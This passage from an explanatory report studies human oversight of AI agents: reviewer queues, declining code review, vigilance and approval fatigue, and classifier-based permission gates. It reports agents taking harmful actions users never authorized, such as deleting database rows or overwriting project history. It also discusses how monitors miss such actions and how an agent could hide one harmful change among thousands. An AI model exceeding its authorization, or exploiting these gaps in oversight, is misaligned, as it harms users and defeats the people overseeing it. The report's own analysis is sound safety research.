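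Even in trading, limits catch extreme orders more easily than mistaken orders that look normal. Knight capped how far an order's price could be from the market price at 9.5 percent, but the cap did not apply to the 212 orders that caused the trouble. It might have done little good anyway, because most of the faulty orders would probably have looked normal individually. Comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it would have revealed the problem, and the SEC criticized Knight for not doing this. An equivalent check for an AI agent would compare what it did with what its user asked for. A program can do this when the request is for 500 shares, but a request to "clean up the database" leaves a great deal to interpretation.

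Markets also recover in ways that other systems do not. When a share falls to one cent, buyers seeking a profit push the price back up, and exchanges can cancel the most extreme trades afterwards. This protection is partial, since Knight had to bear its loss, but that loss could at least be measured in money. Nobody profits from restoring a deleted archive, and the disclosure of confidential documents cannot be undone once a stranger has read them.

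Stopping is also simpler in a market. When trading pauses, existing positions stay where they are, and everyone knows what restarting involves. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's records from one system to another may leave them incomplete in both. Whoever installs a kill switch for such an agent also has to decide in advance where it can safely stop. Otherwise, using the switch may make things worse, as happened when Knight's engineers tried to fix their system and activated the fault on seven more servers.

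## Review queues: one person checking many agents

When one person runs several agents, each agent needs only a little attention, but all of them need it from that person. At Knight Capital, by contrast, a whole staff had one faulty router to deal with. Robotics researchers were the first to work on the problem of dividing one person's attention this way, hoping that one operator could control several robots or drones.

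### How many machines one person can supervise

In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), the computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed a measure called fan-out, the number of robots that one person can keep usefully at work. It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and on the interaction time, which is how long the operator takes to deal with the robot and set it going again:

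fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The 1 in the formula stands for the robot the operator is currently attending to, and rougher versions leave it out. If a robot can work alone for 20 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 20/5 + 1 = 5, because the operator can attend to four other robots before the first one needs help again.

If an agent works alone for 45 minutes and its user takes 15 minutes to check the result and set the next task, the fan-out is 4. But the user chooses how long to spend checking. At the output speed assumed earlier, the agent writes about 101,000 words in 45 minutes. Reading them all would take seven hours, which would reduce the fan-out to 1.1 and leave even a single agent waiting most of the time. If the user spends only 5 minutes, the fan-out rises to 10, but the user can read only about 1,200 words, or a little over 1 percent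 of the output. The formula gives the number of agents a person can keep busy, which can be higher than the number they can oversee.

Neglect time is also harder to judge for agents than for robots. An operator can see that a robot is stuck against a wall, but an agent that has misunderstood its task may go on producing tidy work for hours.

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain studied how operators perform as they control more machines. In a simulation, 42 Navy personnel redirected missiles in flight to urgent new targets while also handling other tasks. They controlled 8, 12 or 16 missiles at a time. With 16, they did markedly worse on three measures of performance and had a poorer grasp of the situation. Performance also dropped once operators were busy more than about 70 percent of the time,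 which Cummings and Guerlain suggested as a more general threshold.

Cummings and Paul Mitchell later added waiting time to the interaction time in the denominator of the fan-out formula. A machine may wait because the operator is busy with another one or has not noticed that it needs help. In the agent example, ten minutes of waiting reduces the fan-out from 4 to 2.8.

The 16-missile figure probably doesn't apply to agents, because agents, unlike missiles, can wait overnight for an answer. More than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers ran at least 16 agents at once. The 70 percent threshold is more likely to apply, because it concerns how busy the operator is and because waiting times in standard queueing models grow quickly above that level.

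### Why a nearly full schedule means long waits

Utilization is the share of a reviewer's working time that incoming work takes up. When agents finish at irregular times, their results form a queue, and the simplest formula for a queue gives the average time that an item spends in the system, from its arrival to the end of its review:

average time in the system = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of items the reviewer can handle in an hour, and arrivals are the number that come in. A reviewer who needs five minutes per item has a capacity of 12.

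| Arrivals per hour | Utilization | Average time in the system | Average number of items in the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 8.4 | 70% | 17 minutes | 2.3 |
| 10.8 | 90% | 50 minutes | 9 |
| 11.4 | 95% | 100 minutes | 19 |
| 12 or more | 100% | no limit | no limit |

Raising arrivals from 10.8 to 11.4 an hour adds 6 percent to the work but doubles the delay, because a reviewer can't use idle minutes to review items that haven't arrived yet. When several items arrive together, the backlog clears only in the reviewer's spare time, and a reviewer who is busy 95 percent of the time has three spare minutes an hour.

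The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Items arrive independently of one another, at a steady average rate. A user who starts ten tasks at once may get ten results at about the same time, which makes the waits longer.
- Review times vary a lot, with many short reviews and a few long ones (an exponential distribution). If every review took exactly five minutes, the wait before a review would halve, and the 100 minutes would become about 52.
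- One reviewer works without breaks, and nobody withdraws an item from the queue.
- The reviewer works at the same speed however long the queue is.
- The result is a long-run average. A queue near capacity takes many hours to settle, so a single day can go much better or worse.

People are least likely to satisfy the assumption of constant speed. If the reviewer in the example shortens each review from five minutes to four, capacity rises to 15 an hour, and the average time at 11.4 arrivals an hour falls from 100 minutes to 17. Reviewers under pressure will probably hurry before they let the queue grow, because delays are obvious to everyone waiting and hardly anybody notices the errors that a four-minute review misses.

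If agents stop until a person answers, the review queue can't grow without limit, because waiting agents produce no new work. Suppose four agents each work for 45 minutes on average and then need 15 minutes of review, with both times varying at random. By the standard formula for a fixed group of machines, the reviewer is busy 79 percent of the time. Each agent waits about 16 minutes per round for review to start, so the four agents finish 3.2 tasks an hour instead of the 4 predicted by the fan-out formula. With three agents, the reviewer is busy 65 percent of the time. Staying below Cummings's threshold would therefore mean running three agents, even though the fan-out is 4.

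### One company's review queue

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized business software company told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at this company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

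The company reached its target in the tenth month. To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues measured how each developer's monthly output changed after they started using AI tools, and compared this with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same over those months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use, reaching about 1.5 times the earlier level in the main estimate. This is fairly good evidence that AI raised output. The comparison doesn't cover the figures on review, which are a single company-wide series that He and colleagues only describe.

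By the end, about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the average reviewer handled about twice as many.

| Share of all pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
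| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests than before, even though the share they reviewed fell. If the earlier shares hold for early 2025, the number of pull requests with a human review rose about 2.4 times, and the number with a written human comment rose about 1.7 times. The number of reviewers grew by a factor close to 1.7, so each person commented on roughly as many pull requests as before. Measuring this directly, He and colleagues found that the median reviewer's commented reviews stayed at about three a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew about ninefold.

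This fits the premise that human review capacity barely grows, but three commented reviews a month is far below what anyone's reading speed allows. The limit was the time reviewers gave to reviewing (H in the formula for direct coverage), which the company could have changed. The reviewers were also developers whose own target had doubled, and that target counted merged pull requests, not careful reviews.

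Delays changed much as expected from the queue formula. Before the surge, nine out of ten pull requests with a commented human review were finished within about 63 hours of the first commit. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. He et al. conclude that the company kept up by sending work around human review, since the reviews themselves got no faster.

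### The quality measures did not move

The company's measures of quality stayed about the same while people stopped doing a large part of the reviewing. The merge rate fell from 91 to 85 percent. AI-written pull requests were as likely to be merged as others by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the one or two weeks after merging AI-written code.

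The researchers take the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality when people stop reading most of the work. Many of the earlier human reviews may have caught little, or the AI reviewers may have caught the same things.

They also warn about what the measures miss. A merge rate means less after the company has made approval easier or automatic. Reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times, so the share of reverts fell even though their number grew. The company may have put its AI label more often on safer changes. None of the measures records incidents, defects that nobody reverted, or code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6 times, faster than any other kind of work, but without the company's records of reported bugs, He and colleagues can't tell whether those fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

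A revert happens only after somebody notices a problem, and a security hole that nobody has exploited yet would not change any of these figures. The study is therefore better evidence about ordinary mistakes, which tend to show up when the program runs, than about the rare harmful action that oversight is supposed to stop. It also covers 28 months at one company that was enthusiastic about AI and set no limits on spending.

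### Open-source projects

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Sixty-one percent had no recorded review, 23 percent had reviews only from AI agents, and 16 percent showed some human participation.

Within projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, human participation was almost equal, at 30.1 percent for AI-written pull requests and 30.8 percent for human-written ones. However, about 26 percent of human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2 percent on human-written ones. Excluding those instructions and messages to other automatic tools, people left about 0.43 comments per AI-written pull request and 0.74 per human-written one. These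 figures still overstate how much evaluation people did, since they include short notes such as "lgtm" (looks good to me).

Duma and colleagues counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, although a maintainer may have read it carefully before approving it. They therefore caution that their results don't prove human oversight has declined.

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared code review in early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026. They studied projects run by prominent AI developers and other large organizations, with between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter. Where they found no sign of AI use, the share of pull requests formally reviewed by another person stayed at about 80 percent. Where they did find signs, the share was typically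 about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when they gave each contributor equal weight.

Human comments per thousand lines of code fell much further. By June 2026 the rate was 36 percent of its early 2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use and 46 percent for the rest. Over the same period, the median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code. Multiplying each rate by that increase suggests that the total number of human comments stayed about level or grew by up to 30 percent, but this is a rough estimate because it combines a median with an overall rate. Fewer comments per line can also mean that the code is wordier or needs less correction.

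Coverage was lowest for what Bodkin and colleagues call fleet operators, 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 pull requests in some quarter. Fewer than 30 percent of these accounts' pull requests had a human review, or about 40 percent counting only projects active throughout, compared with about half in early 2024. Bodkin and colleagues chose the accounts by volume, regardless of AI use, so the group may include ordinary automation that updates version numbers.

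The studies seem to disagree about how much human review is left, but most of the difference comes from what they count.

| Study | Setting | What counts as human review | Latest share of pull requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | One company | Any review by a person, including silent approval | 68% |
| He and colleagues | One company | Only reviews with a written comment | about 21% |
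| Duma and colleagues | Popular open-source projects, AI-written only | Any recorded comment by a person | 16% |
| Bodkin and colleagues | Open-source projects of AI developers and large organizations, no sign of AI use | Formal review by a person other than the author, including silent approval | about 80% |

Studies disagree on whether people review work less closely when an AI wrote it. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests drew about 9 percent more human comments than others of the same size by the same author and took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to the merge, but went through the same number of review rounds. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code. Those findings suggest that reviewers take somewhat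 more trouble over AI-written code, while the open-source comment counts from Duma and colleagues suggest the opposite. Duma and colleagues did not adjust for project habits or the size of the changes, which could explain the difference. All three datasets are consistent with a simpler explanation, that code gets less human review mainly because there is more of it, whoever wrote it.

Open-source reviewers can also refuse work. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, who said they decide whether to review an AI-written pull request by looking for a limited scope, a reason for the change, tests beyond the automatic ones, and a person who answers questions and will look after the code. When these are missing, the reviewer has to supply them, which Rahman and colleagues call "reviewability debt". According to an earlier count they cite, 118 of the 1,000 most popular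 GitHub projects had rules on AI contributions, and about three quarters of those rules required human involvement. These projects limit arrivals in the queue formula and shift part of the interaction time back to the contributor, whereas a person running ten agents alone has nobody to shift it to.

### How developers get through the work

The review records show whether a person commented, but not how they spent their time. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) addresses this through interviews with 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at least weekly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so the developers were describing agents about a year older than the current ones.

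Hardly any of the developers watched agents while they worked. Most gave agents small tasks and checked the result afterwards, and several had found that correcting an agent midway didn't help, so they stopped it and started again. Checking was tiring because the developers had not written the code and understood it only superficially. They also had to check everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed other parts too. In the fan-out formula, a result that needs three full rounds of review has three times the interaction time of a result that needs one.

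To keep up, many of the developers agreed on a plan with the agent beforehand and afterwards judged the work by how good the plan had been. One developer said "I just look at the plan" and did not care what the agent did in between. A plan takes a few minutes to read, but it describes what the agent intended, and the developers complained that agents drift from instructions or make a decision and contradict it hours later.

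The developers used tests for a similar purpose. They assumed code that passed was correct, and when code failed, the failures showed them where to look. Testing is more reliable than reading a plan because it runs the code, but it is only as good as the tests, which an agent often writes as well. One developer proposed that people take full responsibility for the tests and leave the code unread. That would be a real reduction in reading, provided the tests capture everything that matters, including what the program must not do.

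The developers also skimmed, for example by glancing at the names and inputs of new functions or having the agent draw a diagram of how data moves through the program. When the work was unfamiliar, some trusted the agent. One had shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, and another gave two agents the same request and felt safer when the answers agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right if both agents learned from similar material and make similar mistakes.

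Not everyone took these shortcuts. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues made decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Others let agents run freely on prototypes but checked closely when the code was going into an existing product. So the developers spent their time on the work they thought mattered, which is sensible if they judged the stakes correctly.

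Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Their interview study did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through. Twelve of the 17 developers interviewed worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, shows how such a shortcut can fail. (Samir Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so the two are not fully independent.) It describes fieldwork with a biology laboratory team that tested agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have computed the averages for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to stand for the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed, so the answer fell within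 the tolerance and the automatic check marked it correct. The team discovered the mistake only when it went through the agent's steps.

A developer who relied on the test or looked only at the final numbers would have accepted this result. But reading the record can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a question about which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from east to west. The agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words. At 238 words a minute, that takes half an hour to read, so a person could follow about two such questions an hour. The laboratory team had time to study the records because studying agents was its job, and the fieldwork does not show how often a busy reviewer would have caught the fly.

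The same laboratory also had a check that took seconds. In another task, the agent had to work out from video when a walking fly's legs were on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so the two lines should rise and fall in opposition, and if they don't, something earlier has gone wrong. Unlike skimming, this check relies on knowing beforehand which feature of the plot would expose an error. For the errors it covers, it reduces interaction time with little loss of care. It would miss others, such as a frame-counting mistake that shifts every label by one frame and leaves the plot looking normal.

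### Testing whether people still understand the work

Counts of reviews and comments don't show whether anyone understood what they approved, so Bodkin and colleagues propose that AI companies test this directly with comprehension audits. Independent experts choose a piece of research or engineering and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without help from an AI. The experts judge whether these people together understand how the work was designed and what it does. If not, the company must stop releasing anything that depends on the work until they do.

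The audits can be few because they sample. If people would fail on a share f of all the work, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the failure rate is 25 percent, 17 audits have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If it is 5 percent, the same 17 audits have only a 58 percent chance, and reaching 99 percent takes 90 audits. Each audit involves a meeting of perhaps ninety minutes and a lot of preparation by people with rare expertise, so audits would also have to wait in a queue.

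As Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge, the method has not been tried in practice. They designed it to detect a gradual, widespread loss of understanding, and it suits that purpose. But if an agent hid one harmful change in one of several thousand pieces of work, 17 random audits would almost certainly miss it.

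## Approval prompts and fading attention

Reviewers of pull requests run short of time, but people can often miss a dangerous action even when they have plenty of time to read it. The clearest case is the approval prompt, in which an agent asks its user to allow one action, such as deleting a folder or uploading a file, before it runs. Most prompts take a few seconds to read, and the agent waits for the answer, so people have time to stop a bad command, yet they still approve some they should have stopped. Psychologists have studied this kind of failure since the Second World War.

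### Watching for a rare event

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts that in 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators lost about 10 to 15 percent of their efficiency after half an hour. To study the decline in the laboratory, Mackworth built a clock-like device whose pointer jumped about once a second and, at rare and irregular moments, jumped twice as far. Participants watched it for two hours, or roughly 7,200 jumps, and pressed a button when they saw a double jump. The task needed no skill, but accuracy dropped noticeably after about thirty minutes. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* reports that even highly motivated people struggled to stay attentive for that long without making mistakes. The Air Force cut the length of shifts sharply.

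Researchers call this decline in attention the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of research, finds that researchers largely agree on what vigilance is (being "alertly watchful") but not on how changes in it affect people's ability to detect signals. Some theories treat watching as demanding work that uses up a limited mental resource, while others blame monotony. The remedy depends on the cause, because a tired watcher needs rest while a bored one needs something to do. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* reviews evidence that the demands of the task affect how soon the decline begins and how far it goes, so it depends at least partly on how the job is designed.

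A falling detection rate can have two causes, which *Beyond detection rate* separates with signal detection theory. A watcher may get worse at telling signals from harmless events, or may become more reluctant to report anything. The theory measures the ability to tell them apart as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of signals that the watcher reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that the watcher reports. The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose a watcher reports 93 percent of signals and 5 percent of harmless events, so that d′ = 1.48 + 1.64, or about 3.1. If the watcher later reports 70 percent of signals and 0.5 percent of harmless events, d′ is still about 3.1. The watcher now misses about four times as many signals but is no worse at recognizing them.

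The false-alarm rates in this example are invented, but the hit rates come from an experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search for a target in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7 percent of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did. Other researchers have since found the same effect in drivers looking for road hazards, and it also affects trained radiologists and airport screeners.

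One explanation is that people stop looking sooner when they expect to find nothing. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, many misses happen because the searcher never looks at the target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared searches in which 10 percent and 50 percent of trials had a target, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering.

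Reluctance to report a rare target can be reasonable. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, someone who wants to minimize errors should demand 99 times stronger evidence when 1 percent of cases contain a target than when half do. But when someone reviews an agent's commands, a miss can do far more harm than a false alarm, because approving the wrong command can destroy a database, while rejecting a harmless one wastes a minute.

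Wolfe's group tried seven ways of reducing these misses, including slower responses and two people searching together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that improved detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were common and telling people how they had done. This also raised false alarms.

Dangerous approval prompts are probably much rarer than Wolfe's targets. Anthropic's internal monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. If dangerous prompts were that rare, a person who answered 200 prompts a day would see a dangerous one about every 235 working days. No laboratory experiment has tested people at such a low rate, and they would probably miss a larger share of dangerous prompts than they missed of targets at 1 percent.

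### Anthropic's test of human approval

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve commands and file changes. In August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that, for most subscribers, an AI classifier would check proposed actions and allow or block them instead. Anthropic justified the change partly with an experiment on how well people do the same job.

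A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous commands never ran. Testers blocked the command 143 times (13.6 percent), while the classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two blocked a command, so readers can calculate how often both did and how often neither did.

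| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Stopping a command whenever either a tester or the classifier blocked it would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers blocked 15 percent of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of the 116 it allowed. If the two had failed independently, testers would have blocked about 16 of those 116.

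Testers blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. This looks like the decline Mackworth found, but testers who clicked through quickly may also have reached 50 prompts more often than careful ones. Anthropic does not say whether it randomized how late in a session testers saw the dangerous command.

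The early failures are more worrying than the later decline, because testers approved about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even before the prompts had piled up. Rest breaks and shorter sessions might keep the rejection rate from falling from 17 to 5 percent, but testers would still approve most of the dangerous commands. Unlike radar operators, who knew what they were looking for, the testers were busy with a coding task and had no particular reason to expect an attack.

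Every command reached a person, so in that sense direct coverage was complete. But a careful reviewer who read only one command in six, and caught 90 percent of the dangerous ones among those, would have stopped 15 percent of all dangerous commands, more than the testers did. If testers made their mistakes independently, about fifteen of them would have to look at each command for at least one to object as often as the classifier's 89 percent. In practice they would probably overlook some of the same commands, so it would take more.

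Anthropic's usage data are consistent with people approving by habit, though they are weaker evidence. Users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, but a perfect reviewer would approve even more if nearly all the commands were safe. The comparison with plans is more informative. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents for approval, against 3 percent of individual permission requests, so they evidently read some of what the agent shows them. However, they may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, so we can infer little from the rejections about whether they would notice a dangerous step.

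Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. Without the classifier, then, there would often be no check.

### Weighing the comparison

Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers accept an agent that stops less often. It reports that team and enterprise users of auto mode complete about 25 percent more pull requests. The experiment was also artificial. The testers were working on code that was not theirs, and a wrong approval had no consequences for them, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer whose own files were at risk. On the other hand, people who know they are being evaluated usually take more care, and the planted commands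 were meant to be obvious. The sample is large enough that the margin of error on the 13.6 percent figure is only about two points either way.

Anthropic does not report how often testers in the experiment rejected harmless commands. Without that false-alarm rate, nobody can calculate d′ or tell whether the testers were inattentive or merely reluctant to object. If they rejected 3 percent of harmless commands, the same rate at which ordinary users reject all prompts, then the 5 percent they blocked late in a session was barely better than rejecting commands at random.

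Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, but the result favors auto mode more than the data can support. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was rated 7 out of 10 or higher for severity, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database. The figure for auto mode was 2.4 percent.

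Those percentages depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 63 of them seriously harmful. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent even though the modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The result could still be right, but supporting it would require the rate of serious harm across all sessions in each mode and some account of what the sessions were for.

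Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, was more cautious. It reported that the classifier missed 17 percent of real actions that went beyond what a user had authorized. The test had only 52 cases, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. Anthropic drew the cases from actions that an employee refused or somebody flagged later, so the set left out any that nobody noticed. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" was not consent to overwrite a project's history.

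In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed 81.0 percent of the actions it should have stopped. They attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17 percent to a different workload and do not regard the two results as contradictory.

The March post adds that someone who carefully reviews every action would arguably be worse off switching to auto mode, and the August announcement still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems. The experiment cannot settle that comparison because it had no group of careful reviewers. It is good evidence that the classifier stops many more of the obviously dangerous commands than people clicking through prompts while doing something else. The gap is too large to be explained entirely by the testers' lack of personal stakes.

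### Confident while missing defects

People also miss errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a system suggests even when it is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) studied something close to this in a controlled experiment with 36 people, most of whom rated their Python knowledge as intermediate. Each person oversaw a coding agent on six short tasks, and the agent wrote one function per task. The code was correct in two tasks, had an error that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a defect that the checks missed in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

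One participant did nothing on their last silent-defect task, which left 71 of the planned 72. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of these tasks and missed it in 43. In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect, so a manager could not have used it to decide whose work needed a second look.

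In 65 of the 71 cases, participants went beyond the compulsory check, but their extra checks were often the wrong ones. One task asked for a running total of a customer's charges, and the faulty code ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or telling the agent to "check" its work would not necessarily reveal this. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could expose the defect. They missed its meaning in five of those, and in four more they recognized the defect but failed to fix it. They fixed the other 26, and two more defects that came to light by different routes bring the total fixed to 28.

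Asking the agent to check its own code may not help much, because agents also overlook evidence against their conclusions. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 68 runs, the record contained evidence of the error before the failure, but an agent acted on it in only seven of those. No person checked the annotations, so the exact numbers are uncertain.

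Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. They also spent a larger share of the successful sessions not typing, which may mean that they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably show who was overseeing well, which makes automatic detection of attention lapses look less promising.

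After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done. In the second round they caught 51 percent of the silent defects, up from 28 percent. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they understood the results better. Some of the improvement may come from learning the task. The benefit of a visible failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing checks, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

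The experiment doesn't isolate automation bias, since nobody reviewed the same code without an agent or without the reassuring checks. Catch rates also ranged from 8 percent on one task to 75 percent on another, so the average depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. One participant said the tasks felt low stakes and hadn't seemed worth more effort. The study does show that people can feel sure of their work, and be visibly busy checking it, without having tested the part that is wrong.

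### What better design could change

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that many of these failures come from what agent developers and employers do, rather than from fixed limits of the human mind. The first of their two arguments is that agent interfaces present information in a form that suits the agent's processing, so a person trying to get a job done must also judge a long stream of tool calls and reasoning. Anthropic's testers were in a situation closer to this than to Mackworth's clock test.

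Mitchell and colleagues also argue that using agents wears away the skills needed to check them, or, in their phrase, "oversight degrades the overseer". The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the operator is least prepared when the machine finally needs help. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop as well. If developers train agents on people's approvals, and tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favor confident, easily skimmed explanations, which make problems even harder to notice.

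The evidence for the first part is stronger. Dissanayake and colleagues found that more skilled programmers fixed more silent defects, with beginners fixing 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent. People with more experience of AI agents did neither better nor worse. This result does not support the claim about lost skill, but it does not refute it either, because a study of 36 people at one moment cannot show a gradual decline. The long-term argument rests partly on self-reports and early studies of other tasks, such as essay writing. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. The interview study of developers is not an independent check, because Passi co-wrote it.

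Mitchell and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. The first is that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and asks for permission, so the user has to keep track of a whole plan as it unfolds. The second is that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. This second reason is plausible, but it also makes it hard to know whether today's findings will hold for the next generation of agents.

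Among other remedies, Mitchell and colleagues propose asking reviewers to write down their own judgment before they see the agent's, requiring a reason at important decisions, grouping related changes for review, and letting software check whatever needs no judgment. Employers could rotate people between tasks, schedule breaks and have staff regularly work without AI. They could also stop rewarding the volume of output, which was the company target in He and colleagues' code-review study. Mitchell and colleagues concede that better interfaces alone will not fully cure approval fatigue from long sessions, and that users may dislike designs that make them think harder.

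Some changes to approval prompts would raise the limit on how much a person can oversee. A prompt that reads "this deletes 4,000 files that have no backup" leaves the reader much less to work out than the raw command does, and a person who has to state what would go wrong is less likely to click by reflex. Software can also remove routine prompts, so that a larger share of the remaining ones deserve attention. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed agreed on plans and also set the agent's limits before it started, which let them do part of the judging without interruption.

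Planted errors address rarity more directly. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous. Adding 50 fake dangerous prompts to every 1,000 would raise the share that a careful reviewer should reject to nearly 5 percent, while adding 5 percent more reading. Wolfe's result suggests that feedback on such cases could help, as does the improvement in the second round of the Python experiment. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn, and *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases was no more sensitive than having two people read each image. Planted errors are therefore better established for measuring attention than for restoring it.

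Friction uses up reviewers' limited time. If a question such as "what would this break?" takes 30 seconds to answer properly, answering it at 10 prompts a day takes five minutes, while answering it at 200 takes an hour and forty minutes. Users would probably soon start giving the same answer every time. Better design can therefore improve how people handle a small number of decisions, but it does not let them handle many more. A faster agent will ask for more decisions unless something else selects the ones a person needs to see.

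## Summaries: what a short account leaves out

Unlike an approval prompt, a summary condenses everything the agent did, and the user judges the whole job from it. Models can write summaries for thousands of agents at once, so summaries could in principle keep pace with the agents. Their value for oversight depends on whether they include any harmful actions the agents took.

### How layered summaries work

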